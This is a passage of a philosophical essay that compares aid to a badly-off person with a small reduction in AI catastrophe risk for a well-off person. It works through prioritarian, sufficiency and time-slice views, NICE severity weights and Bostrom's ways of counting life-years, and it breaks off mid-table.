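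Expected-utility prioritarians apply the priority weight to Ben's expected well-being, not to his well-being in the outcome where he dies. If the AI work removes all of his baseline risk, the chance of death he faces before anyone acts, his expected well-being rises from 79.9996 to 80. That tiny gain gets little weight because it occurs near the top of the scale. Amina's claim to aid is then about 19,060 times as strong as Ben's claim to safety, and the tie moves to about 18.2 points. Whether the weight is applied before or after taking the expectation matters as much here as a moderate change in gamma.

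Each of these figures compares one claim with another. They don't show whether the small claims of billions of people could add up to more than Amina's.

### Mixing prospects and outcomes

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think both prioritarian formulas leave something out. Final-utility prioritarians can't distinguish a gamble within one life from a gamble between two lives, as the case of Albert and Bob showed. Against expected-utility prioritarians, they use the case of Edie and Fred, who can either both have 60 for certain or have a coin toss decide which of them gets 80 and which gets 40. Each has an expected level of 60 either way, so expected-utility prioritarians are indifferent. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey find it clear that both should have 60, because the coin toss is certain to leave one of them at 40 and brings no compensating benefit. A final-utility prioritarian with logarithmic weights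 agrees, and would value the coin toss only as much as giving each of them about 56.6 for certain.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that a person's prospects and final level of well-being both matter, and they offer a thought experiment for finding out how much each matters. In one option, a coin toss decides which of Gina and Herb gets 80 and which gets 40. In the other, Gina gets less than 80 for certain and Herb gets more than 40. If the certain option barely narrows the gap, the coin toss seems better because it gives Herb a chance at 80. If the certain option brings them both to 60, it is plainly better. The less the gap has to narrow before someone prefers the certain option, the more they care about how lives actually go relative to prospects. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey would switch to the certain option fairly early.

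A prioritarian could weight both quantities and add them. But when only one person is involved, this combination can still favour 60 for certain over a gamble between 40 and slightly more than 80, even though the gamble has higher expected well-being. This is the same problem as in Cathy's case, so Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey reject the prioritarian version and develop an egalitarian one.

Their calculation has three steps. For each possible outcome, the first combines each person's final well-being, u, with their expected well-being, E(u), into one number, m = u + φ(E(u)), where φ is a curve that flattens as it rises. The second finds the value of m that would make the outcome equally good if everyone had it. For example, if two people having 50 each is as good as one having 40 and the other 80, the unequal outcome is worth 50, not its average of 60. (In symbols, this value is ψ⁻¹ of the average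 of ψ(m), where ψ is another flattening curve.) The third averages these values over all possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability.

The mixture itself changes little in the comparison between Amina and Ben. If φ is the square root, as Nebel assumes for simplicity, aid adds 3 + (√33 − √30), or about 3.27, to Amina's number. The AI work adds about 0.00042 to Ben's expected number. The ratio of these gains is about 7,740, only slightly above the unweighted ratio of 7,500. Any substantial priority for Amina must come from the second step, where she counts for more because she is worse off than Ben.

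Oddly, that second step means a gamble that affects only one woman can become wrong because it would leave her better or worse off than a man it doesn't affect, who may have died long ago. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey accept this because they think unfairness always depends on how one life compares with another.

Nebel's main objection concerns φ, the curve that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey need for choices where it is uncertain who will be born. In Nebel's example, a doctor's patient may have a rare condition. If she has it and the doctor does nothing, she will have a daughter, Cat, whose life will be barely worth living. If she doesn't have it, she will have a son, Dan, whose life will be excellent. The doctor could intervene to make sure the child is Cat either way, but her life would then be one unit worse than that of whichever child would otherwise have been born. The table gives each child's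 m, using the square root.

| | Condition present (55%) | Condition absent (45%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Cat: 1 + √1 = 2 | Dan: 81 + √81 = 90 | 41.6 |
| Intervene | Cat: 0 + √36 = 6 | Cat: 80 + √36 = 86 | 42 |

If the doctor intervenes, Cat's expected well-being is 0.45 × 80 = 36, and she has this prospect even if she ends up at 0. The mixed view therefore favours intervening, although the child will be worse off than the one who would be born if the doctor did nothing, whether or not the mother has the condition. Nebel thinks this can't be right, because an option with a better outcome in every possible state of the world must be better. He traces the mistake to the flattening of φ. If prospects counted at a constant rate, doing nothing would score higher, at 74 to 72.

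A second objection is to counting prospects as part of how well someone has done. If a chance that came to nothing still made a person better off, then someone whose friend secretly bought them losing lottery tickets would be better off for it. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey hold that such a chance was still worth seeking for the person's sake when the decision was made. That seems true, but it gives a reason to choose an option rather than a reason to think the person's life went better.

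Voorhoeve (2021), in *Equality for Prospective People*, replies that an outcome can be better because of the chances that came before it. Suppose two dying patients need the same kidney, and holding a lottery for it takes time while both are in pain. If the first patient wins, both end up worse off than if the doctors had given that patient the kidney immediately. The outcome still seems better in one way, because the second patient had a fair chance. This reply is convincing in the kidney case, where the second patient could otherwise complain of never having had a chance. It is less convincing for Cat, who has a better life if the doctor does nothing and has nobody in her world to envy. Voorhoeve also gave up part of the earlier proposal, which he now thinks took too narrow a view of equality. He replaced it with separate measures of how equal people's lives are and how equal their prospects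 are, including the prospects of people who might have been born.

Handfield (2018), in *Egalitarianism about expected utility*, makes two further criticisms of how the 2016 view measures life chances. The first is that the measure can't be applied to choices that affect how many people exist without taking on the problems of average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being and so implies that adding a happy person to a happier population makes things worse. The second is that the measure isn't always consistent with the ideas that motivated it. Voorhoeve sets these criticisms aside because they mainly concern varying populations, or lives so bad that it would have been better never to have lived them. Amina and Ben already exist, and an early death wouldn't change that, so neither the population problem nor the case of Cat and Dan bears directly on their claims.

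Nebel's alternative compares people's complaints. A person has a complaint only if another option would have turned out better for them and the chosen one did not maximise their expected well-being. The complaint is stronger the more they lost and the worse off they are, and it is discounted by its probability. If a donor chooses aid and Ben dies in a catastrophe that the AI work would have prevented, he has a strong complaint, but it is heavily discounted because the chance of it arising is only 1 in 100,000. If Amina dies in the same catastrophe, she has no complaint, because choosing aid maximised her expected well-being.

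### Should the discount come before or after the comparison?

Partial aggregation includes a claim in these sums only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. This test could compare what people might lose, or those losses multiplied by their probabilities. The choice hardly arises ex ante, because a person's expected gain already includes the probability. Ex post, a claim belongs to whoever ends up in a certain position, such as "the person who would die if nobody acts", and it starts out as the full loss, before any discount for probability.

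Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses a flight path to argue that claims should be discounted for probability before they are compared. A new route over a remote island would save a great many passengers a lot of time, but it would put the island's only inhabitant at a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Suppose, for illustration, that the islander would lose 40 units by dying, that the probability of this is one in a billion, and that each passenger would gain a ten-thousandth of a unit. Before any discount, the islander's claim is 400,000 times as strong as a passenger's, so the passengers' claims are disregarded. Discounting the islander's claim afterwards doesn't help, because no other claim is left to outweigh it, so the airline could never use the route, however safe its planes became.

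If we apply the discount first, the islander's claim shrinks to 0.00000004 units. Each passenger's claim is then 2,500 times stronger, so the route is acceptable. Since people accept risks like this all the time, the example is a strong argument against comparing undiscounted losses on both sides.

Curran also gives a more direct reason for discounting first. Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road, with nobody else nearby to help. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but most people would say he has to cross. On Voorhoeve's account, a claim is too weak to count if the person who has it would be obliged to give it up for the competing claim. A claim to avoid a tiny risk of death therefore doesn't count against somebody else's likely death, even though both claims are about avoiding death.

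Tiny risks to enough people can mean many deaths. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar compares one person who has a 1/2 chance of dying with a large group in which each person has a 1 in 10 million chance. If the group has a billion people, about a hundred of them would be expected to die. If we ignore each small risk instead of adding them up, the rescuer has to help the one person, and would still have to if the group were a thousand times larger. Lazar thinks this is obviously wrong.

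He sets four tests for a rule about risky choices. When the possible harms are equally serious, many small risks should be able to outweigh one large risk. No number of possible headaches should outweigh one person's high risk of death, but enough of them should outweigh a very low risk of death. Sometimes they should outweigh it even when the choice recurs so often that somebody will almost certainly die, as with driving.

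To pass these tests, Lazar compares a full harm on one side with a risk on the other. A passenger wouldn't have to accept a delay to spare the islander a one-in-a-billion risk, so the delays count. The islander's possible death counts too, but Lazar then discounts it for probability, which leaves it with almost no weight, so the planes can fly. His rule therefore avoids Curran's objection even though it discounts some claims only after deciding that they count. It also allows the small risks in the large group to add up. However, the rule is more complicated and measures the two sides differently.

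If we discount first, we compare Amina's 3 units with Ben's 0.0004. His claim would then count only if the cut-off were below one part in 7,500, or one part in 13,750 with logarithmic weights. On Lazar's rule, Ben's possible loss of 40 units is large enough to count against Amina's certain 3, and we discount his claim when we add it to other people's.

If we compared full losses on both sides, which the flight path case gives us reason not to do, Amina's claim would be the one in doubt. Her 3 units are 7.5 per cent of Ben's 40, or 13.75 per cent with the logarithm. If a claim had to be at least a tenth as strong as its rival to count, Amina's would count only if we gave priority to the worse off.

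## Which is more urgent, severe deprivation or a large threatened loss?

Amina is badly off and would gain a little from aid. Ben is well off and could lose half of his lifetime well-being in a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the more urgent case should come first could choose either of them, because people use "urgent" for several different facts about a person.

### What "urgent" can mean

Imagine three patients. The figures show how well each is doing in a single year, not over a whole life.

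| Patient | This year | Next year without help | Next year with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Bella | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Carl | 80 | 45 | 80 |

Ada is the worst off now, but she is recovering. Bella will be the worst off if nobody helps. Carl has the most to lose, 35 points, although even without help he would end up better off than Ada or Bella.

Prioritarians usually have Bella's situation in mind. Arneson (2014), for example, ties priority to how badly off the person would be without the benefit. Kamm (2015), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, describes a case in which everyone is equally well off now, but some twenty-year-olds will die at 50 and others at 65. Research could give the first group five more good years or the second group seven. Kamm suggests it may be right to choose the five years, because those people would otherwise have much shorter lives.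 Priority to the worse off must be fairly strong to justify that choice. If years lived stand in for lifetime well-being, logarithmic weights slightly favour the seven years, and gamma must be above about 1.3 to favour the five.

People in extreme poverty are badly off now, and most of them will still be poor next year without help. A comfortable person whom a catastrophe is about to kill is not badly off now, but will be without help.

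Scanlon and Nagel, who made "urgency" a common term in this debate, used it mainly to describe the kind of interest at stake. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argued that we judge urgency by objective standards, not by how strongly people want things. A man might willingly go hungry to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument is still weaker than his claim to help with getting food. Scanlon admitted that the reasons for preferring an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. Nagel similarly described political systems that give everyone an equal claim to have their most urgent needs met before other people's less urgent ones. On this view, the hungry clearly take priority over people who want luxuries. It is less clear how to rank hunger against death, since staying alive is as basic an interest as eating.

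Neither of them had deadlines in mind. Elliot Porter (2024), in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, objects that their usage therefore misses how the same reasons can become more urgent over time. A nurse's reasons for giving CPR, for example, become more urgent with each minute that a patient's brain goes without oxygen. Porter also denies that a deadline is itself a reason to do anything. A pushy salesman's deadline isn't a reason to buy. A donor who can pay for both nets and AI work might fund the one with the earlier deadline first. If the donor can afford only one, the earlier deadline doesn't make its benefit more important.

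Kamm gives "need" and "urgency" her own distinct meanings in the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993). In *Priority and Time*, McKerlie (1997) explains that need corresponds roughly to how badly a person's whole life goes, and urgency to how badly off the person is at a particular time. When Kamm discusses organ transplants, need depends on how much adequate conscious life someone will have had before dying. If a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old will both die this week without a new liver, their cases are equally urgent, but the 25-year-old normally has the greater need.

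McKerlie finds the word "urgency" misleading here because it suggests a special concern with the present. Suppose a doctor can use a drug to relieve one person's pain today or save it for someone who will be in worse pain next year. The doctor should save the drug on a view that gives priority to people at the times they are worst off, yet most of us would call today's patient the urgent one.

### The case for deprivation

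One reason to put Amina first is that she doesn't have enough, whatever anyone else has. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is that people have enough, not that they have the same. If ten people each need five units of medicine to survive and there are only forty units, all ten will die if each gets four, but eight can survive if they get five each.

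Philosophers call views like this sufficiency views. Crisp proposed one in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003). He gives absolute priority to people below the level at which compassion is appropriate, unless the benefits to them are trivial. Among those people, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Above that level, no one has priority. Crisp asks us to imagine giving fine wine either to the rich or to the super-rich. It is hard to see any reason to favour the rich, but a prioritarian who always gives less weight to benefits for people who are better off must favour them slightly.

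Other philosophers put need ahead of the size of the benefit. In *Meeting needs and respecting persons*, Symons (2019) argues that once a treatment would do a patient at least some minimum amount of good, only the severity and urgency of the patient's need should count, not how much more the patient would gain. Symons cites Joseph Raz's remark that we care about inequality because of "the hunger of the hungry".

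We can test the appeal to deprivation by making the threatened losses equal. Suppose a drought will certainly reduce Amina's lifetime well-being from 30 to 20, and an illness will certainly reduce Ben's from 80 to 70. A donor can prevent only one loss. Most people would protect Amina, and with logarithmic weights her claim is about three times as strong as Ben's.

Deprivation can make up for a fair amount of uncertainty. Suppose Ben's loss is still certain, but Amina has only a 50 per cent chance of losing the ten units. With the same weights, her claim is still stronger, and would be at any chance above about 33 per cent. Without priority to the worse off, the claims would be equal only if her loss were certain too.

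A sufficiency view with absolute priority puts the claims of people below the threshold first, however unlikely their loss is. If the threshold is at 35, Amina is below it and Ben is well above it, so her claim comes first even if the drought has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, which is much harder to accept. Crisp could reply that removing such a small risk is a trivial benefit, but he would have to discount the ten units she might lose by their probability before judging whether the benefit is trivial.

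Another problem for Crisp's view is that a threshold of 35 puts raising Amina from 30 to 33 ahead of saving Ben's life, because Ben's lifetime well-being is 40 even if he dies early. Moving the threshold to 45 gives Ben's death some of the special weight. But then the verdict depends on whether a rich person who dies young has had "enough", and sufficiency theorists have no obvious way to settle that. Giving benefits below the threshold a large but finite weight would avoid these results, and it would make the view much closer to ordinary prioritarianism.

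### The case for the larger loss

The opposing argument starts from how much one person would lose. Kamm compares an incurably blind person who will also have arthritis with a sighted person who will become nearly blind. A doctor can treat only one of them. The blind person will be worse off if the doctor treats the other, and may well attract more compassion. Kamm still thinks it acceptable and reasonable to prevent the near-blindness, because it is so much worse than arthritis.

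The case is similar if Ben is certain to die early without treatment. He stands to lose 40 units, while Amina stands to gain three from aid. Even if he died early, he would have had the better life, with 40 units to her 30. With logarithmic weights, his claim is about seven times as strong as hers. I doubt many people who care about poverty would think Amina's modest gain in income more urgent than saving his life.

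This doesn't show that priority to the worse off is a mistake, because the priority need not be absolute. McKerlie gives this answer to the philosopher David Brink, who worried that priority based on a person's overall condition would mean giving a trivial benefit to someone badly off before meeting the urgent need of someone slightly better off.

The case for the larger loss is strongest when one person would bear all of it. Kamm makes this point against Peter Singer, who suggests comparing benefits to different people by looking at the choices people would make within their own lives. If people would give up half of their remaining years to avoid quadriplegia, Singer concludes that curing two quadriplegics is as good as saving one person's life, provided that all three would live equally long. Kamm applies this reasoning to a permanently damaged ankle that makes life 5 per cent worse. Over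 ten years, each cure is worth half a healthy year, so curing 21 ankles would be better than saving someone who would live for ten more years. She thinks this can't be right. Anyone who agrees with her should also hesitate to weigh the sum of many small income gains against one person's death.

The appeal to a large loss is weaker when the loss is only a risk, which is why Ben's claim was so weak when the AI work lowered his chance of death by only 1 in 100,000. Kamm discusses the same issue without any difference in wealth, in a choice between treating people who have AIDS and preventing new infections. Suppose, for illustration, that the money could save ten patients who would otherwise certainly die, or lower the risk of death for each of a million people by 1 in 50,000, which would prevent about twenty deaths. Everyone in both groups could lose their life, but on one view of fairness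 that Kamm describes, the ten patients still come first because nobody in the larger group faces anything like their risk when the money has to be spent. Kamm stipulates that the deaths would happen at the same time either way, so that being certain to die isn't confused with dying sooner.

### How health services measure severity

Health services have had to quantify these ideas. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health and a year in poor health counts as less. They can then calculate how many QALYs a patient will lose to an illness if they get only the treatments already in use.

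Absolute shortfall is that number of lost QALYs. Proportional shortfall is the same loss as a share of the QALYs the patient could otherwise have expected. If Qh is the expected future health of people of the same age and sex in the general population, and Qc is the expected future health of patients with the condition, then:

- absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc
- proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) / Qh

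Norway has used absolute shortfall to judge severity, and the Netherlands has used proportional shortfall. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what new medicines the health service should pay for, uses both. Wailoo's *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (2024) gives the cut-offs, which were still in force when he updated it in September 2026.

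| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.85 | below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | at least 0.95 | at least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one. It also discounts future health by 3.5 per cent a year, so a QALY many years away counts for much less than one today.

Wailoo calculates the shortfall for a group of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women. With existing care they can expect 6.031 discounted QALYs, compared with 11.96 for similar people in the general population. Their absolute shortfall is 11.96 − 6.031 = 5.93, and their proportional shortfall is 5.93/11.96 = 0.50. Both are well below the cut-offs, so the weight is 1. Patients of this age could hardly ever reach 12 on the absolute measure, because they have fewer than 12 QALYs to lose. But they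 could get the top weight on the proportional measure if their illness left them with less than about 0.6 QALYs.

Younger patients can qualify more easily on the absolute measure. Wailoo also describes twenty-year-olds who would normally live to 80 in full health but whose illness halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. Without discounting, they lose 35 of their 60 QALYs. With discounting, they lose roughly 13 of 25, so their proportional shortfall is about 0.53, nearly the same as the 62-year-olds'. But 13 is above the absolute cut-off, so each QALY they gain gets a weight of 1.2.

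These weights affect how much the health service will pay. From April 2026, NICE raised its standard threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. A weight of 1.7 lifts the threshold to between £42,500 and £59,500 for each unweighted QALY. In *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals*, analysts at the consultancy Lumanity found that companies claimed the extra weight in only 38 of the 280 appraisals that NICE published from 2023 to 2026.

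Both shortfalls measure how badly off patients will be without the new treatment, compared with healthy people of the same age. NICE counts the benefit of the treatment separately and then multiplies it by the weight. It takes no account of past health, so someone who has been ill since birth gets no extra credit for those years, and NICE's idea of severity is closer to Kamm's urgency than to her need. (The idea that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings" would count those years.)

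Poverty doesn't count as severity unless it shows up as ill health. Wailoo notes that when a disease mainly affects poorer people, comparing them with the whole population overstates the disease's severity, because poorer people would have died younger anyway. His point is reasonable if the aim is to measure the effect of the disease. Someone who wants to give priority to the worse off may still prefer that comparison, because it counts poorer people's shorter lives as part of the severity.

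The severity of an AI catastrophe on these measures would depend greatly on when we applied them. Anyone it killed immediately would lose all their remaining QALYs, so rich and poor victims would both have a proportional shortfall of 1 and a weight of 1.7. But NICE uses the average expected health of everyone in the patient group. If we treated people facing a 1 in 100,000 risk of sudden death as patients, their average proportional shortfall would be 0.00001 and their weight would be 1.

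### Does the public want severity to count?

NICE used to favour treatments that prolonged the lives of people who were about to die. Under this "end-of-life" rule, nearness to death made a case urgent. NICE replaced the rule with the severity weights in January 2022 (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, 2025, *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*). According to the Office of Health Economics (OHE), critics thought the old rule too narrow, and British surveys typically found no public support for giving extra weight to the end of life.

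Support for the old rule is not a good guide to support for severity weights, since people may care about how much health a patient loses without caring especially about the last few months of life. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* tests severity directly using the person trade-off, in which respondents compare the same kind of health gain for patients with more and less severe conditions. If someone thinks that helping 100 very ill patients is as good as helping 170 mildly ill ones by the same amount, that person's weight for the very ill is 1.7. OHE used patients who lose 20 per cent of their expected QALYs as the mild group, and aimed to estimate the weights and the points at which people start to regard a condition as severe or very severe.

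We can't use NICE's weights to measure public opinion, because the budget also constrained them. Staff explained in NICE's *Board meeting* papers for September 2024 that the change had to be neutral in its effect on other care. A larger weight would have taken more treatment away from other patients. NICE could have ended up with a weight of 1.7 even if the public strongly favoured the severely ill.

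### Hupfer on present need and human survival

A health service makes the same kind of choice again and again, so a small preference for one group can eventually move a lot of money. Elizabeth Hupfer raises a similar worry about longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral imperative. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, a summary of her 2025 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, she cites Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who estimate that $100 saves 0.025 lives if spent on bed nets and adds a trillion lives, almost all in the distant future, if spent on preventing an AI takeover.

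Hupfer argues that if donors always followed such figures, they would systematically neglect people in need today, especially in poor countries. Any single grant might do no harm, but she compares the pattern to a law that doesn't mention a minority but moves resources away from it over ten years. Many people would say the law had seriously harmed that minority.

Hupfer argues that longtermists lack a principled way to balance present need against human survival, and she doesn't offer a formula herself. If they say that seriously harming people today is always wrong, they have to give up longtermism whenever it leads to serious neglect of those people. If they say that high enough stakes can justify the harm, the trillions of possible future lives will justify it every time. They can accept the neglect, which many people find counterintuitive, or look for a new principle that sometimes puts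 present people first. Hupfer considers several such principles and rejects them.

Her dilemma depends on the number of future people. If we count only people alive today, at most about eight billion lives are at stake, so a very small reduction in risk does not necessarily outweigh every present need. But her point about repeated choices still applies. There will nearly always be a larger loss to guard against, and if donors always guard against the largest one, people like Amina could wait indefinitely for help.

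## Should people be ranked by their whole lives or by how they fare now?

A woman who lived comfortably until a war destroyed her home may now be poorer than a young farmer who has never had much. Which of them is worse off depends on how much of each life we count. On the whole-life view, the worse-off person is whoever has lower well-being from birth to death. On the time-slice view, it is whoever is doing worse during some shorter period, such as this year. The farmer probably has priority on the whole-life view, and the woman has priority on the time-slice view.

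Prioritarians usually rank people by their whole lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view in terms of lifetime well-being. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) compares two worlds. In the first, Amy and Bob each have 10 units of well-being in the first period of their lives and 20 in the second. In the other, each has 15 in both periods. If well-being simply adds up over time, every life totals 30 units, so the two worlds are equally good on the whole-life view. A time-slice prioritarian, who gives priority to the worse off within each period, would prefer the steady lives if the weights are logarithmic. Each steady life scores 2 × ln 15, or about 5.42, while each uneven one scores ln 10 + ln 20, or about 5.30.

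### Compensation within a life

The best argument for counting whole lives is that a good period can make up for a bad one in the same person's life. Someone who spends three miserable years training as a doctor gets the career that follows. If someone else got the career, the person who trained would have received nothing in return. The separateness of persons is therefore a reason to compare whole lives rather than periods within them. McKerlie notes in *Justice and the Elderly* that Nagel thought equality concerns people's prospects "from birth to death".

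Time-slice prioritarians can also object to ordinary prudence. Suppose a woman can have 20 units of wellbeing in each half of her life, or save while she is young and have 12 and then 30. Saving raises her lifetime total from 40 to 42 and affects nobody else. But with logarithmic weights on each half, her life's score falls from about 5.99 to 5.89, because the loss falls in the half where she has less. Andrić and Herlitz, in *Prioritarianism, timeslices, and prudential value*, argue that any view which gives some weight to time slices has this problem, because it implies that delaying gratification can make a person's own life better but the outcome worse.

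This objection is much like the one to choosing the city for Cathy, but it concerns periods of a life instead of possible futures. In *Timeslice Prioritarianism, Prudence, and Weak Pareto*, Cato and Hirose (2024) reply to Andrić and Herlitz and call the two principles behind the objection only "purportedly uncontroversial". Still, it is hard to see what would be bad about the woman's decision to save.

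Adler also doubts whether people have a definite level of well-being at each moment or stage. How good the doctor's training years were for her may depend partly on whether she ever got to practise. If so, we can't always assess each year separately and then add up the results.

### Taking turns at being badly off

The argument for looking at shorter periods starts from the fact that past happiness does little for someone who is suffering now. McKerlie has defended it since the 1980s with cases in which people take turns being badly off. *Making sense of age-group justice* (Bidadanure, 2016) discusses two of them. In one, old people live in miserable, overcrowded retirement homes while the young live in lovely residences. The old once lived in those residences, and the young will eventually move to the homes. In the other, two castes in a feudal society swap places every twenty years, so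 that each dominates the other for equal parts of their lives.

If we compare only whole lives, nobody in either society is worse off than anyone else. Once the first caste has ruled for twenty years, a whole-life egalitarian has a reason to insist that the second gets its turn. McKerlie contrasts this with an approach that aims to reduce inequality at each time and does not compensate for past inequality. Someone who took that approach would end the domination immediately, even though the second caste had never ruled.

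Most people find both societies objectionable, but the castes are weaker evidence for time-slice priority than they first appear. Suppose the lower caste has 10 units and the upper caste has 20, and they swap places after twenty years. In a second society, without castes, everyone has 10 for the first twenty years and 20 for the next twenty. Time-slice prioritarianism ranks the caste society and the casteless one equally, because it counts only people's absolute levels in each period. Anyone who thinks the caste society is worse must therefore have some other reason. Bidadanure argues that such cases are wrong partly because of how people relate to one another, since domination is objectionable even when everyone takes a turn at dominating.

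The retirement homes support time-slice priority better, because the old people there are badly off in absolute terms. But Norman Daniels offers a rival explanation. He proposed that a fair division between age groups is the one a prudent person would choose when spreading resources over a single life, and nobody prudent would plan to spend their last years in misery for slightly more luxury in youth. McKerlie replies that a prudent planner might spend most of the resources earlier, even if the result was extreme misery in old age. Improving the lives of the very old and very ill takes a lot of money and achieves little, and many people won't live long enough to use what they set aside. McKerlie thinks there is still a reason to help the person who is miserable now, though claims based on people's whole lives, or a larger benefit to somebody else, may outweigh it.

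Larry Temkin also argued against comparing only whole lives, and *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003) accepts his case as decisive. The paper proposes comparing two people's best periods, then their second-best periods, and so on. By this measure, there is inequality between a steady life and an uneven one with the same total, but none between the castes, because their best and worst periods match.

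McKerlie has come to accept several kinds of priority together. In *Dimensions of Equality* (2001), McKerlie argues that priority is easier than equality to apply to particular times. *Priority and Time* contains a narrower version of priority at particular times, which applies only to needs such as the relief of suffering. Suppose one patient is in terrible pain and another is in less pain but is worse off overall at present, perhaps because of loneliness and debt. A time-slice prioritarian who looks at everything in the patients' present lives might give a painkiller to the second. On McKerlie's narrower version, it should go to the first, because reducing intense pain has special value. This fits what most people think about painkillers, and they can still use whole lives as the basis for sharing out income or years of life.

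Nils Holtug defends an intermediate view in *Persons, Interests, and Justice*. On his view, the value of a benefit depends on its size and on how much interest the person has, when they receive it, in the other benefits in their life. Someone with advanced dementia may have little such interest in the pleasures of a career they no longer remember. Those pleasures would then do little to weaken the person's claim to help, though they would count fully against it on the whole-life view.

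Turn-taking also assumes that everyone lives long enough to have a turn. Sá Valente (2023), in *Longevity and Age-Group Justice*, argues that a theory of fairness between young and old must take unequal lifespans into account. If a disaster killed everyone in the feudal society after the first twenty years, the lower caste would have had 10 units and the upper caste 20, and nothing could even them out. The risk of early death therefore gives people who compare whole lives a reason to worry about inequalities they would otherwise expect to be temporary.

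### Four ways to count years

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that priority to the worse off favours building advanced AI sooner. He distinguishes four ways in which length of life could affect how well off someone is. A person might be worse off because they have fewer years left, because they have lived fewer years so far, or because their life is shorter in total. On the fourth view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer than that makes nobody significantly better off.

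Bostrom compares the first three using a case about a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who have the same genetic condition. Both will die at 30 without a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 20-year-old is worse off by years left, with 10 against the child's 20. The 10-year-old is worse off by years already had. They are equal by total years, at 30 each. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He thinks their claims are probably equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's may be stronger.

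The case is a good objection to counting only years already had, but it depends on everyone knowing that the 10-year-old will reach 30. Unlike years already lived, future years are usually uncertain. If the child had a one-in-five chance of dying at 15 from something else, their expected lifespan without the therapy would fall to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27 years, and they would also be the worse off of the two by total years. When everyone faces the same sudden danger, years already had are a good guide to who would have the shortest life if it happened.

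The 10-year-old has another twenty years in which someone could produce a second dose, while the 20-year-old has ten. That is a practical reason to treat the 20-year-old first, and it doesn't depend on who is worse off. So the thought that the 20-year-old might come first also gives little support to counting the years people have left.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, pain and loneliness. If medicine could restore youthful health, he sees no reason why years after seventy should stop being valuable. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

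This is a convincing reply to the claim that years after seventy are worth nothing, but the study shows less than it seems to. Someone with a year left may want every month of it and still agree that a year at 80 adds less to a life than a year at 30. Bostrom allows that a life-year may be worth less to people who already expect to have many, and notes that few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. A softer version of the full cup, on which later years count for less but still count, would fit both facts. Rejuvenation also belongs to the future he is discussing, whereas a donor choosing between bed nets and a small cut in AI risk mostly has to think about old age as it is now.

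### Fair innings and lifetime health

People can also accept everything Bostrom says about the value of later years and still think the young should come first. On the fair innings view, which the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams discussed in the 1980s and 1990s, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life or health. Someone who dies at 25 has missed part of that span, while someone of 85 has already had more than their share. Bostrom points out that this is a view about fairness. If it became normal to live to 500, the fair innings would grow too, whereas the full cup would still hold about seventy years. An 85-year-old may therefore have a great deal to gain from another year and yet have a weaker claim to it than the 25-year-old, and the survey of hospital patients is not evidence for or against this.

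Lifetime priority for health, unlike the fair innings view, has no cut-off. The worst off are the people who will have had the fewest QALYs by the time they die. This counts past health, which the severity weights used in England leave out. Suppose one patient will have had 80 healthy years without treatment and another 90, and treatment would give each two more. Both have passed a fair innings of 70, so the fair innings view gives neither priority. Lifetime priority still gives the first patient a slightly stronger claim.

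Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim (2014), in *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, asked people to weigh lifetime health against the size of a benefit. The median respondent valued a QALY for someone with 10 lifetime QALYs 3.3 times as much as a QALY for someone with 70, and a QALY for someone with 25 lifetime QALYs 2.5 times as much. These medians conceal fundamental disagreements among respondents, so they are better evidence that people are willing to give priority to those with less lifetime health than of how much priority they would give.

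*Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism* objects that the approach assumes a given state of health adds the same amount to a life whenever it comes. Ten years of illness may be worse for someone if they take up all of childhood than if they are scattered across adulthood. If two patients are in equal agony, and one will have had 45 QALYs at death and the other 75, the approach gives the first some priority for the only painkiller, but many people would toss a coin. McKerlie's special priority for intense suffering would explain why.

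### Four people, with and without a catastrophe

The choice of measure matters most when people differ in both age and wealth. Suppose there are four people: a poor child and a rich child, both aged 5, a poor adult of 60 and a rich adult of 80. Each has always been poor or always been rich, and a year adds half a unit to a poor person's lifetime well-being and one unit to a rich person's. The rich child can expect a slightly longer life than the rich adult. Bostrom predicts this pattern for wealthy countries, where children stand to benefit from decades of medical progress and people of about 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans.

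| Person | Age now | Age at death if nothing happens | Lifetime well-being if nothing happens | Lifetime well-being if all die next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor child | 5 | 66 | 33 | 3 |
| Poor adult | 60 | 76 | 38 | 30.5 |
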